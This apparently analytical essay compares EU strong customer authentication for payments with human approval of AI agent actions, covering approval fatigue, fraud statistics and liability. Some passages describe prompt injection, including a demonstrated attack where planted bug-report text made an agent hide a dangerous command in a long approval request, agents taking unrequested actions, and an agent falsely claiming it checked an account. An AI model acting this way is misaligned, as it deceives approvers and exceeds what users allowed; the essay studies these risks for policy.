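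The statements on the experimental screen were also always correct, which could not be guaranteed in a real product. In a separate test without volunteers, the monitoring software behind the screen detected 107 of 120 violations. Some screens would therefore omit the problem, and a person who had come to rely on the summary might not look further.

### Many requests and little checking

Most people face an SCA challenge fairly rarely. In 2024, 40% of card payments used SCA. At that rate, someone who pays by card twice a day would authenticate less than once a day on average, including the times they type a PIN in a shop.

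Agents ask for confirmation far more often. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. At that rate, a user would get 36 requests in a session of 500 actions.

People approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone is little evidence that people have stopped checking. Card payers presumably approve almost every strong customer authentication challenge too. To tell justified trust from approval fatigue, a test has to include a request that people should refuse and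 measure whether they refuse it.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on programming tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

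Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default in its product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer on a real project. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. But even if developers on real projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss nearly half.

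The volunteers in the approval-screen experiment refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative screen. They can be compared only roughly with Anthropic's testers, because the tasks differed. The volunteers had nothing else to do, and half the requests they saw should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous request in the middle of other work. Much of the problem may therefore be that dangerous requests are rare and people's attention is divided, which better wording would not change.

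Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. The company interprets the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. Users may also reject plans more often because they want a different design, even when the plan is safe.

People also adjust how closely they check. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. These practitioners checked more or less closely depending on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time available and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

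Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because people also approve doubtful actions when they receive few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who reviewed each action individually approved roughly 40% of those seven. Some may have welcomed the extra help, so some of these approvals may have been deliberate.

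Long use may weaken oversight in a different way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who delegate work to an agent gradually lose the skill and context they need to judge that work, an effect the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation. If they are right, a finance manager who has approved an agent's invoices for two years may be worse at spotting a false one than a manager who still processes some by hand.

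People who approve fewer actions individually may still be supervising the agent. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on a study by Anthropic. The Decoder also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent slightly more often. At least some of them seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

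### Fewer and better requests

Wang and colleagues reject the conclusion that people should be removed from the loop, citing browser warnings about insecure websites as a precedent. In the 2000s, the vast majority of users ignored these warnings. Many more people heeded them after researchers simplified the language, showed the warnings less often and made safe defaults automatic.

The precedent supports redesign, but it does not show that people came to understand the risk. The designers of a new warning for Google's Chrome browser conceded that they had failed to make it well understood, and credited its success to visual cues that steered people towards the safe choice. Such steering works when people lose little by turning back, so it would work less well for the finance manager, who has to pay most of the invoices.

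Asking less often would also give people time to use a better screen. Volunteers needed a median of 33 seconds with the rearranged facts. At that rate, 36 requests would take about 20 minutes of concentration, while five would take less than three. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. It opens by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the first may be safer because the person still reads each request. The model assumes fatigue and does not measure it, but the decline that Anthropic reported fits the assumption.

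An agent can safely ask less often when someone can undo what it does. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them at the end. It still asks the user before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a login key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and the user had to respond less often. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to reject.

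A law could follow the same principle and require prior approval only for actions that are serious and hard to reverse. Microsoft made a similar argument in a response to a US government consultation, proposing that only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites that response. The €18,400 transfer would probably need approval under such a law, and so would the chlorine change, because nobody can recall water that people have already drunk.

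But cutting the number of requests does not guarantee better decisions. Some of Yan's participants set general rules beforehand and so received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. They let through about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than those who judged every action. Participants had individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so the rules were not the main cause. The two groups' systems differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot establish that having fewer requests made people less careful.

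Developers have handed much of the checking to other AI systems. In OpenAI's snapshot, a second agent reviewed the 720 actions and stopped to ask the user about only three. In Anthropic's study, the company's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers had caught 13.6% of the same commands. Both checks consider what the user intended, so the finding by Wang and colleagues that no production system used a model for this purpose is out of date.

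Neither company presents its system as a guarantee. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But a law that required a person to approve every routine action could make agents less safe if it led companies to replace an automated check with approval by a tired person. A better law would let software approve routine actions and require a person to approve, on a full screen, the few that could do serious harm.

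Regulators would also need to know whether those people were paying attention. Anthropic's method suggests a test in which a company occasionally plants a harmless but plainly wrong request among the real ones and records whether the approver refuses it. The manufacturer, for example, could insert an invoice from a supplier it has never used, and cancel the payment if the manager approves it. The share of planted requests that people refuse would measure their attention directly, unlike an approval rate.

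## How much fraud fell where authentication was applied

Planted requests would show whether approvers pay attention, but not whether their approval prevents harm. Payment regulators can get closer to answering that question, because they know how much criminals steal from payments with and without SCA. Card fraud has been consistently lower with SCA, and remote card fraud fell when supervisors began to enforce the rule. It is much less certain how much of this was due to SCA, because the EU introduced the rule without a comparison group. Bank transfers with SCA, however, have a higher fraud rate than those without it.

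### Card fraud before and after enforcement

The longest data series begins in 2008, when card networks started reporting fraud to the ECB. It covers cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area, a somewhat larger group of countries than the EEA. Fraud peaked in 2008 at 0.048% of the value of card payments. By 2019 it had fallen to about 0.036%, or €1.87 billion, according to the ECB figures in Finextra's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly*.

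In 2021, the first year after the EEA's enforcement deadline, card fraud fell to €1.53 billion, or 0.028% of the value of card payments, according to the ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023). Remote card fraud, committed online or by telephone, fell by 12% that year, which the ECB links to the introduction of strong customer authentication.

The timing supports the ECB, because remote card fraud barely fell in the year before enforcement but fell clearly in the year after. Rolfe's *One year on from enforcement* puts it at about €1.50 billion in 2019, and the ECB's percentages imply about €1.46 billion in 2020 and €1.29 billion in 2021.

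Some of that fall might have happened anyway. The online fraud rate in Italy and in Europe had been declining since 2016, three years before SCA legally took effect, according to Ardizzi, Bonifacio and Painelli in *Payment card fraud*.

Better chip-card security also reduced fraud in the same years. Losses from counterfeit cards in shops and cash machines fell by 37% in 2020 and 42% in 2021 as industry standards spread worldwide, according to the ECB's *Report on card fraud in 2020 and 2021*. SCA for online purchases did not cause that drop, so the fall in total card fraud overstates its effect. When Europe adopted chip cards, criminals turned to remote payments and to regions without chips, according to Banque de France (2023). If the remaining counterfeiters moved online in 2020 and 2021, the figure for remote fraud would understate the effect of SCA.

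In CPO Magazine's *Where Are They Now*, one company asked whether nearly a year of enforcement had reduced fraud rates and, based on its own data, answered "not quite". But its customers may not be typical, whereas the ECB's figures come from 20 card networks.

Card fraud has not continued to fall since. According to EBA and ECB figures, it was 0.026% of payments by value in the first half of 2022, 0.034% in the first half of 2024 and 0.031% in the second half. These figures are not directly comparable with the older series, because they come from payment providers instead of card networks and count cash withdrawals separately. The two authorities also urge caution about trends over only three years. There was little reason to expect a further fall, since the share of card payments with SCA slipped from 67% to 64% by value over the same period.

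### Card payments with and without SCA

Regulators can also compare payments with and without SCA in the same period, which avoids the problem of other conditions changing over time. The table gives card results from the EBA's data for late 2020, the later figures from the EBA and ECB, and *Rapporto sulle operazioni di pagamento fraudolente in Italia* (Ardizzi, Figoli and colleagues, 2026), a half-yearly Bank of Italy report.

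| Period and place | Payments compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020, EEA | Remote card payments with and without SCA | Fraud rate 70–80% lower with SCA, by value and by number |
| 2024, within the EEA | All card payments with and without SCA | Fraud rate twice as high without SCA, by value and by number |
| 2024, counterpart outside the EEA | All card payments with and without SCA | Fraud rate without SCA three times as high by value and four times by number |
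| Second half of 2025, Italy | Card payments not subject to SCA and all others | Payments not subject to SCA made up 8% of value but 24% of fraud |

If the fraud rate is 70–80% lower with SCA, it is roughly three to five times as high without it. The first row covers only remote payments, while the second includes payments in shops, so the smaller gap in 2024 may not mean that SCA's advantage shrank. In 2024, the fraud rate by value was 13 times as high for remote card payments as for payments in shops, so the gap in the second row depends partly on how many online purchases were made with and without SCA.

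The data for 2020 were also incomplete. Two Italian banking bodies, ABI and CERTFin, pointed out in their response to the EBA that SCA had been in force only briefly and that several countries were not yet reporting.

The Italian comparison groups exempted payments with authenticated ones, so it is better evidence about the rule's scope than about the authentication step. Fraud can also change considerably for other reasons, which makes a 12% fall in one year less impressive. In the same report, Italy's fraud rate for remote card payments fell by about a fifth between the first and second halves of 2025, from 0.074% to 0.060% by value, although no new SCA requirement had started.

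None of these comparisons is an experiment, because providers and merchants, rather than chance, decide which payments go through SCA. Issuers tend to challenge payments that look suspicious, which raises the fraud rate of the group with SCA. The group without SCA includes many purchases from foreign merchants, which are riskier for reasons unrelated to SCA. These two biases work in opposite directions, so the true effect of SCA could be larger or smaller than the twofold difference within the EEA.

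### Why authenticated transfers show more fraud

Credit transfers show the opposite result. In the EBA's data for late 2020, remote transfers with SCA had a higher fraud rate than those without, and the same is true in the figures for 2022–2024.

The EBA and ECB do not think this means SCA is less effective. They explain that providers typically apply it to larger or riskier transfers and exempt many that criminals have little interest in. In 2024, slightly more than half of the remote transfers without SCA were either between a customer's own accounts, which would gain a thief nothing, or made by companies through secure corporate systems.

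An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a bank exempts 1,000 low-risk transfers and applies SCA to 1,000 high-risk ones.

| | Exempt, low-risk transfers | Authenticated, high-risk transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds if the bank had not used SCA | 1 | 20 |
| Frauds that happened | 1 | 4 |
| Published fraud rate, by number | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SCA prevented 16 of the 20 frauds that would have happened without it, a reduction of 80%. Someone who saw only the published rates would conclude that it made fraud four times as likely. The bank's records would never contain the figure of 20, because those transfers did go through SCA.

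The authorities' explanation is plausible, but the published rates cannot confirm it. If the high-risk transfers would have produced only 5 frauds without SCA, the bank would still have reported 4, and SCA would have prevented one. The benefit for transfers may be modest, because most transfer fraud in 2024 involved manipulation of the payer, which SCA does little to stop.

### Comparing each bank with itself

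In *The security of retail payment instruments*, Cologgi (2023) tried to reduce the selection problem by following the same providers over time. The study, published by the Bank of Italy, uses half-yearly reports by 554 Italian providers from the second half of 2019 to the second half of 2021. Its statistical model controls for lasting differences between providers, such as better software or more careful customers, and for changes that affected all of them at once, such as the pandemic.

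Cologgi estimated how much a provider's total fraud rose when it processed more payments of a given kind. Fraud rose by about 0.31% when domestic remote card payments without SCA rose by 1%, and by about 0.13% when those with SCA rose by the same amount. The second figure is 58% lower, which Cologgi interprets as a reduction of about 60% in the risk of fraud. For electronic money, which includes prepaid cards, the equivalent reduction is about 80%.

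Yet the plain fraud rates for domestic remote payments with electronic money were almost identical, at 0.056% with SCA and 0.053% without. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on the method, which can suggest a benefit where none exists. Suppose SCA did nothing, and a bank authenticated a third of its payments. A 1% increase in the authenticated payments would raise total fraud by about 0.33%, and a 1% increase in the others would raise it by about 0.67%. The first figure would be half the second only because there were half as many authenticated payments.

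Italian providers applied SCA to 11% of remote card and electronic money payments in 2019 and to almost half in 2021, so this could explain much of the 58%. The method also makes exempted payments, an even smaller group, look safer than authenticated ones.

As SCA spread in Italy, the fraud rate for remote card payments fell by 52% by value, but it is hard to tell how much of that fall SCA caused. If authenticated payments had carried average risk and SCA had stopped all fraud among them, the rate would have fallen by only about 44%, so something else must have contributed. Providers may have authenticated the riskiest payments first, other security measures may have improved, or criminals may have moved to easier targets abroad. Cologgi estimates that SCA saved about €25 million a year in Italy by assuming that the fraud rate would otherwise have stayed at its 2019 level. The rate had been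 falling since 2016, so it might well have fallen further without SCA.

### Fraud that moves elsewhere

Any comparison of payments with and without SCA is accurate only if protecting one group doesn't affect fraud in the other. If criminals switch to the unprotected group, the gap exaggerates the benefit. Suppose there are 10 frauds in each of two groups of 1,000 payments, and a bank then applies SCA to one group. Criminals move six of their frauds from that group to the other. The bank now records 4 frauds with SCA and 16 without, a fourfold difference, although the total is still 20.

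Nobody knows how much of this happened with SCA, but some of it probably did, given the experience with chip cards. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, mostly because of credit transfers, so a regulator who looked only at cards would have missed most of the increase. The overall fraud rate stayed at about 0.002% by value, so part of the increase reflects growth in payments.

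### When some must authenticate and others need not

A better test could have compared fraud in European countries that had started enforcement with fraud in those that had not, since start dates varied. The Netherlands, for example, made two-factor authentication the norm for bank transfers in September 2019 but did not require it for online credit card purchases until January 2021, according to DNB's *The introduction of two-factor authentication for home shopping credit card purchases*. Britain's final deadline came more than fourteen months after that.

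Cologgi's study does not do this because it covers only one country. The EU's fraud reports are little help, since they cover all member states only from the first half of 2022, by which time the deadline had passed everywhere in the EEA.

Evidence from Canada is closer to an experiment. Between March 2021 and February 2022, three major Canadian banks introduced two-factor authentication, one as a requirement and two as an option. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Two-Factor Authentication (2FA) in Mitigating Account Takeover Fraud* (2026) used intelligence from illicit markets to track how many of the banks' accounts criminals had compromised. The number fell significantly at the bank that required two-factor authentication, but not at the two that offered it as an option.

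The study covered only one bank, where something else may have changed at the same time, and it counted compromised accounts rather than stolen money. The difference is still plausible, because customers who turn on an optional safeguard are probably the careful ones who needed it least. The same could happen with AI agents if users can switch off confirmation. Many users who later lost files had switched it off.

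### Actions the user never asked for

The case for SCA is strongest where someone other than the cardholder starts the payment, which accounts for about 90% of card fraud by value. The EBA (2025) concluded that SCA remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, though its effect on credit transfers is less clear.

By the same logic, confirming AI actions should work best when the agent does something its user never asked for. Suppose hidden text in an email leads the manufacturer's agent to prepare a transfer to a stranger. The finance manager, who was not expecting to pay anyone, receives a request to approve it and has good reason to refuse. If a criminal instead changes the account number on the €18,400 invoice, the request looks routine because the manager did want to pay that supplier. Confirmation will probably catch fewer such cases.

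Lawmakers should not expect a reduction of 60% or 80% even for actions nobody requested. Much of SCA's protection comes from the second factor, which a thief with stolen card details usually lacks, so the payment fails even if the cardholder never looks at the phone. An AI agent's request goes directly to the person who can approve it, and the experiments by Yan and Anthropic suggest that this person often will.

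A confirmation law could keep part of that advantage by treating silence as refusal. If the manager did not answer on Sunday evening, the transfer would wait. A product that made the transfer anyway after ten minutes without a reply would lose this protection.

### Reporting from the start

Europe has data for debating the effect of SCA because Article 96(6) of PSD2 requires payment providers to report fraud to their national authorities, which pass combined figures to the EBA and ECB. Providers report the number and value of all their payments and of the fraudulent ones. They separate payments with SCA from those without, and give the type of fraud, the location of the other party's provider and who bore the losses.

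The total number of payments matters as much as the number of frauds. Without an equivalent total for AI actions, neither the reports of damaged files that Zhong and colleagues collected nor the incident reports that California's SB 833 once included could produce a rate. A law on AI actions could require companies to report, for each type of action it covers:

- how many such actions their agents took, and how many of these a person had to confirm;
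- how many requests people refused;
- how many actions later caused a defined harm, such as a payment to the wrong account or a permanent loss of files;
- whether the user had asked for the harmful action.

The last item would test the prediction that confirmation works best against unrequested actions. A regulator could also define these harms more easily than it could define a mistaken approval.

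Thirteen countries reported no direct debit fraud in 2024. The EBA and ECB suggest that this may be because providers do not always have to find out whether a customer who asked for a refund was a victim of fraud. An AI company that never investigated complaints could likewise report no problems. A law requiring confirmation of AI actions should therefore also require companies to investigate at least a sample of the actions that users reverse or complain about.

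Reporting also has to begin before the rule takes effect. The EBA's reporting guidelines became available only in January 2019, eight months before SCA legally took effect, and reporting did not cover all member states until 2022, so Europe has no complete provider data from before the change. A year of reports on AI actions before confirmation became compulsory would provide a baseline, but agents are improving so quickly that it would soon be out of date.

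For that reason, a law also needs a comparison group. Supervisors gave the payment industry more than a year of extra time but did not use the delay to learn anything. Lawmakers could instead randomly assign companies to start in January or July. Regulators would compare the two groups over those six months and watch for criminals moving to companies that had not yet started. Leaving half the plants without a safeguard would be unacceptable for actions such as changing the chlorine dose. For those actions, every plant could require approval from the first day, and the groups could test different approval screens.

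The groups would have to be large. Suppose one in 5,000 of the payments that agents make goes to the wrong account, and confirmation halves that rate. With 100,000 payments in each group, regulators would expect about 20 errors without confirmation and 10 with it, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. With a million payments in each, they would expect about 200 and 100, which would be convincing. A single manufacturer would never see the effect in its own records, so companies would have to report to a common authority in the same format.

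## When the person who confirms has been deceived, and who pays

In Europe, criminals now get most of the money they steal through credit transfers by manipulating the payer, which SCA does little to stop. Victims have usually had to bear the loss, partly because they confirmed the payment themselves.

### A call from the bank

Suppose a retired teacher answers a call that shows her bank's number. The caller has faked the number, a technique called spoofing. He says a thief has broken into her account and she must move €9,000 to a "safe account" the bank has opened for her. She opens her real banking app and types the account number he reads out. The app shows the payee and the amount, she confirms with her fingerprint, and the bank sends the money. The criminal moves it on within minutes.

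Every technical check has passed. The phone and the fingerprint are hers, and the authentication code matches the payee and amount on her screen. Dynamic linking prevents anyone from altering the payment, so the full €9,000 goes to the criminal. The lie was about why she needed to pay, and the bank's authentication system doesn't check that.

In other scams, a message appears to come from a daughter with a new phone number, or a criminal posing as a supplier emails new bank details to the manufacturer. According to the EBA and ECB, criminals often use social networks to find victims, learn about them and gain their trust.

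The caller could instead have asked the teacher to read out a passcode and then sent the money himself. The two calls might sound almost the same to her, but the law treats them differently.

### Why these scams have grown

Between 2023 and 2024, manipulation of the payer rose from 65% to 74% of credit transfer fraud by value, and from 55% to 71% by number. EBA and ECB figures imply that criminals took about €1.3 billion through manipulated transfers in 2023 and about €1.9 billion in 2024. This increase was roughly nine-tenths of the rise in total reported payment fraud, from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion.

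SCA may have caused the shift by leading criminals who could no longer use stolen credentials to deceive the people who held them. A comparison of cards and transfers gives this some support. Many card payments still do not require SCA, and manipulation made up only 8–9% of card fraud by value in 2024. Transfers usually require SCA, and manipulation is the main method of transfer fraud. But transfers also offer criminals more money. The average fraudulent transfer in 2024 was €2,155, against €76 for a card payment, so a long phone call is more likely to be worth the trouble.

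The timing fits less well, because supervisors had been enforcing SCA since 2021 and no new requirement explains a jump in 2024. If criminals had merely switched methods that year, other kinds of transfer fraud should have fallen by about as much as manipulation rose. They fell by well under €100 million, while manipulation rose by more than €500 million. Still, SCA may have kept those other kinds from growing, and criminals may have taken years to adapt.

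Instant payments are another possible cause. They reach the payee's account within ten seconds, which leaves little time for the bank to notice a scam or for the victim to reconsider. In the EU countries with complete data, the number of instant transfers rose by 98% between early 2022 and late 2024, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%. By value, however, fraud grew more slowly than instant transfers overall, at 59% compared with 74%. Fraud through ordinary transfers also rose by about a third over the same period, so instant payments cannot be the whole explanation.

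The effect of social media is harder to measure. The EBA and ECB consider it important but give no figures. In December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). Even if the accusation is correct, it does not show how many people lost money after seeing these advertisements.

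SCA probably pushed some criminals towards deception, but most of the growth in 2024 must have had another cause. Requiring human confirmation of AI actions could have a similar side effect, because an attacker who can no longer get an agent to send money on its own has a reason to deceive the person who approves the transfer.

### Who bears the loss

Payment users bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, but 38% on card payments. Their share was 53% for both direct debits and cash withdrawals, and 26% for electronic money. The EBA attributes the high figure for transfers mainly to scams. It puts total losses on transfers at €2.2 billion, so users lost roughly €1.9 billion.

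These averages combine very different national figures. Users bore as little as 12% of card losses in some countries and more than 87% in others, even though PSD2 applies to all of them. In Ireland, users bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that providers recorded in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). The EBA and ECB suggest that liability rules and the ease of getting redress may explain the variation in users' shares. A law on AI actions could likewise include a right to compensation that few people manage to obtain.

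Transfers and cards differ mainly because of the legal question of whether the payer authorised the payment. PSD2 entitles customers to a refund if they did not consent to a payment or the provider carried it out incorrectly. It gives no such right to customers who authorised a payment because someone impersonated a third party, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Combatting payment account fraud* explains. Under PSD2 alone, the retired teacher would probably lose her €9,000.

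Authentication is a technical check, while authorisation is a legal conclusion about consent. If the caller obtains the teacher's passcode and sends the money himself, the payment is authenticated but she hasn't authorised it. If he deceives her into making the transfer herself, she has authorised it. She loses the same amount in both cases, but she has a clear right to a refund only in the first, and even then the bank may argue that she was grossly negligent.

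European regulators once used "authenticated" and "authorised" more loosely. In a footnote to their fraud report, the EBA and ECB acknowledge that legal thinking has changed since 2018, and that authentication does not automatically mean a payment was authorised.

### What the new EU regulation would change

A new Payment Services Regulation would give some deceived customers a right to a refund, but it is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and the final round of political negotiations was on 26 November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*, 2026). The Council, which represents national governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026, citing the Council's voting results). The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and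 the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the articles on checking payees' names after 27 months. If the EU publishes the regulation in January 2027, banks would have to give the new refunds from about November 2028.

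Published summaries disagree about several details. The Portugal Brief dates the Council's adoption to 5 November, but Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported it on 29 October, which matches the voting results. The same news agency says the regulation will apply gradually, 18 to 21 months after publication. Mondaq's *PSD3 and the PSR* puts the bank's deadline for refunding a victim at 10 business days, but the agreed text sets it at 15. The shorter period appears in the Parliament's version of April 2024, which Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024) reproduces. That version also covered fraud by criminals who posed as any public or private body.

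The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) is narrower. Under Article 59, a consumer gets a full refund if a criminal posed as the consumer's own payment provider and used a channel attributed to it, such as its phone number, email address or a copy of its website. The consumer must tell the provider and the police without undue delay. The provider then has 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal. The retired teacher would normally get her money back, but a father who sent €9,000 to someone posing as his daughter would have no claim under this article.

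A provider can refuse a refund if the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, but it has to prove this. It must first invite the consumer to explain what happened, and it can't treat silence as proof of guilt. Under Article 55, if a customer denies having authorised a payment at all, a record of SCA does not necessarily prove that they authorised it or were grossly negligent.

Who pays depends largely on what counts as gross negligence. The Council of the EU text describes it as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN in readable form beside the card. A court should also consider how new and complex the scam was, whether the customer had fallen for the same type before, and whether the provider gave clear and specific warnings. Because countries interpret the term differently, the negotiators encourage the EBA to issue guidelines.

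The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) proposed a stricter standard for customers, under which failing to read an approval message carefully before accepting it would count as gross negligence. The agreed text does not include this example. A similar standard for AI approvals would treat normal behavior as gross negligence, since 86% of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command.

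Article 65 may help some victims whom Article 59 leaves out. A provider that has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment. If it doesn't, the payer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently, and the provider has to prove that it followed the rule. The article's wording does not limit this protection to consumers or to frauds in which the criminal poses as a bank. The father and the manufacturer could have a claim if their bank's monitoring had given it good reason to suspect fraud. An unusual payment is not enough by itself, so the outcome would depend on what the bank knew.

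The negotiators rejected a refund for every deceived payer because of the cost to providers and the risk that customers would become less careful (moral hazard). Comments in an earlier Council of the EU paper also objected that a provider has no control over lies about the payee or the purpose of a payment. *Shared Liability*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, warns that compulsory refunds would attract criminals who pose as victims.

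### Britain's broader refunds

Britain has adopted the broader rule that the EU rejected. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, whoever the criminal pretended to be. The maximum refund is £85,000, and the bank may deduct up to £100. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost equally, so both have a reason to stop the fraud. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

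| Scam | PSD2 (current EU law) | New EU regulation | UK rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller poses as a consumer's bank | No right to a refund | Full refund | Refund up to £85,000 |
| Someone poses as a consumer's daughter | No right to a refund | Only if the bank had good reason to suspect fraud | Refund up to £85,000 |
| A firm pays an altered invoice | No right to a refund | Only if the bank had good reason to suspect fraud | Only for very small firms, up to £85,000 |

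The UK's Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the rule's first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in cases it covered. Under the earlier voluntary system, banks returned 62% of losses from such scams in 2023, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second includes cases the new rule would not cover.

It is less clear whether the rule has reduced fraud. UK Finance recorded 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, and losses fell 2% to about £451 million, but the rule applied only in the last quarter of 2024. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell again. If the promise of a refund had made customers much more careless, the number of cases would probably have risen. The fall in cases is only weak evidence against moral hazard, because banks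 also had a new reason to block suspicious payments.

### Checking the payee's name

Banks can also give payers information that does not come from the criminal. Since October 2025, according to The Portugal Brief, euro-area banks have had to compare the payee name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account before sending a euro transfer. The new EU regulation would extend this check to all credit transfers. If a transfer went wrong because the check was missing or faulty, the payer's bank would have to refund it, and could recover the money from the payee's bank if that bank was at fault.

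The Portugal Brief reports that the Bank of Portugal's service ran the check on 404 million payments in its first year, but that figure doesn't measure how much fraud the check prevented. In Britain, where the record is longer, the largest banks had introduced a similar check by mid-2020. Losses from deceived payers still rose from about £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021, according to UK Finance. They might have risen more without the check, but it clearly did not stop these scams.

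The check should work best for altered invoices. If the finance manager types the supplier's name and the account belongs to a stranger, the bank will warn of a mismatch. The check is less useful to the retired teacher, because the caller can tell her in advance to expect a mismatch and ignore the warning. If she does, the bank may not refuse the payment solely because of the mismatch.

### When the agent gives a false account

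The person who approves an AI action can be deceived in two ways. In the first, an outsider deceives both the agent and the approver. For example, a criminal changes the account number on the €18,400 invoice, the agent copies it correctly, and the manager approves an accurate description of the wrong payment. This closely resembles existing payment fraud, and a payee-name check could help.

In the other case, the false statement comes from the agent. It might tell the manager that the account number matches earlier payments when it never compared them. The model may have made a mistake, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a document it read. In 2025, the security company Checkmarx demonstrated such an attack on Claude Code. Text planted in a bug report led the agent to produce a long, harmless-looking approval request that pushed the dangerous command out of view.

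Ordinary payments have no exact equivalent, because a banking app does not normally explain why the customer should pay. The closest case is a caller who poses as the bank, since the victim trusts the channel. EU negotiators agreed that victims of this fraud should get a full refund, partly because providers can do more than consumers to stop it. The argument is stronger for AI agents, because the developer builds the agent and, in many products, the screen where it asks for approval.

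The rule on payee names could be a model for a law on such statements. If a company tells an approver "this account has not changed" and that is false, the company should bear the loss, as a bank would for a faulty name check. Companies would then have a reason to check the firm's payment records instead of relying on the agent's description. But they might also tell the approver less, so the law would have to specify which facts a request must include.

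A delay can help too, because many scams depend on urgency. Under the Council of the EU's text of the new regulation, a spending limit that a customer raises remotely takes effect after four hours, although customers can change or switch off the delay. A criminal who talks someone into raising the limit therefore can't normally empty the account during the same call. An agent could hold the first payment to a new account number for four hours, giving the manager time to phone the supplier on a number already on file.

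### Who should pay after an approval

Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An injured person still has to establish a legal claim, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

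A confirmation requirement would often give the developer someone else to blame. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could say that the customer's finance manager approved the payment. Suppose a Californian firm loses $20,000 to an altered invoice and proves that the developer was negligent. If the court assigns 70% of the fault to the firm because its manager clicked "approve", the firm recovers $6,000. Its contract with the developer may reduce this further.

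The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that people may blame the human nearest to an automated system for a failure that human had little control over. A manager with 36 requests to answer and one line of text about each would fit her description.

There are good reasons to keep companies liable after an approval. The developer decides what the request says, and the business that deploys the agent decides how many requests each employee must answer. Both can learn from thousands of cases, while the manager sees only a few. If every approval shifted liability to the customer, a developer could also protect itself by asking about everything, which would worsen approval fatigue.

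The main argument against making developers pay is that approvers may check less if someone else pays for their mistakes. British case numbers offer some reassurance about consumers, but they are weak evidence about employees, who usually don't lose their own money anyway. Some decisions depend on facts only the user knows, such as whether the firm needed the brackets it ordered. A developer that had to pay for those mistakes would raise prices or stop offering agents that handle payments. Small developers would find this hardest. Some customers would also falsely claim that an agent had misled them, as ECIPE fears with payment refunds.

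These objections count against making developers pay for every mistaken approval, but they do not justify treating an approval as a complete defence. A law could instead allocate the loss according to the cause of the mistake:

- The developer would pay if the request was false or left out a fact that the law required it to show.
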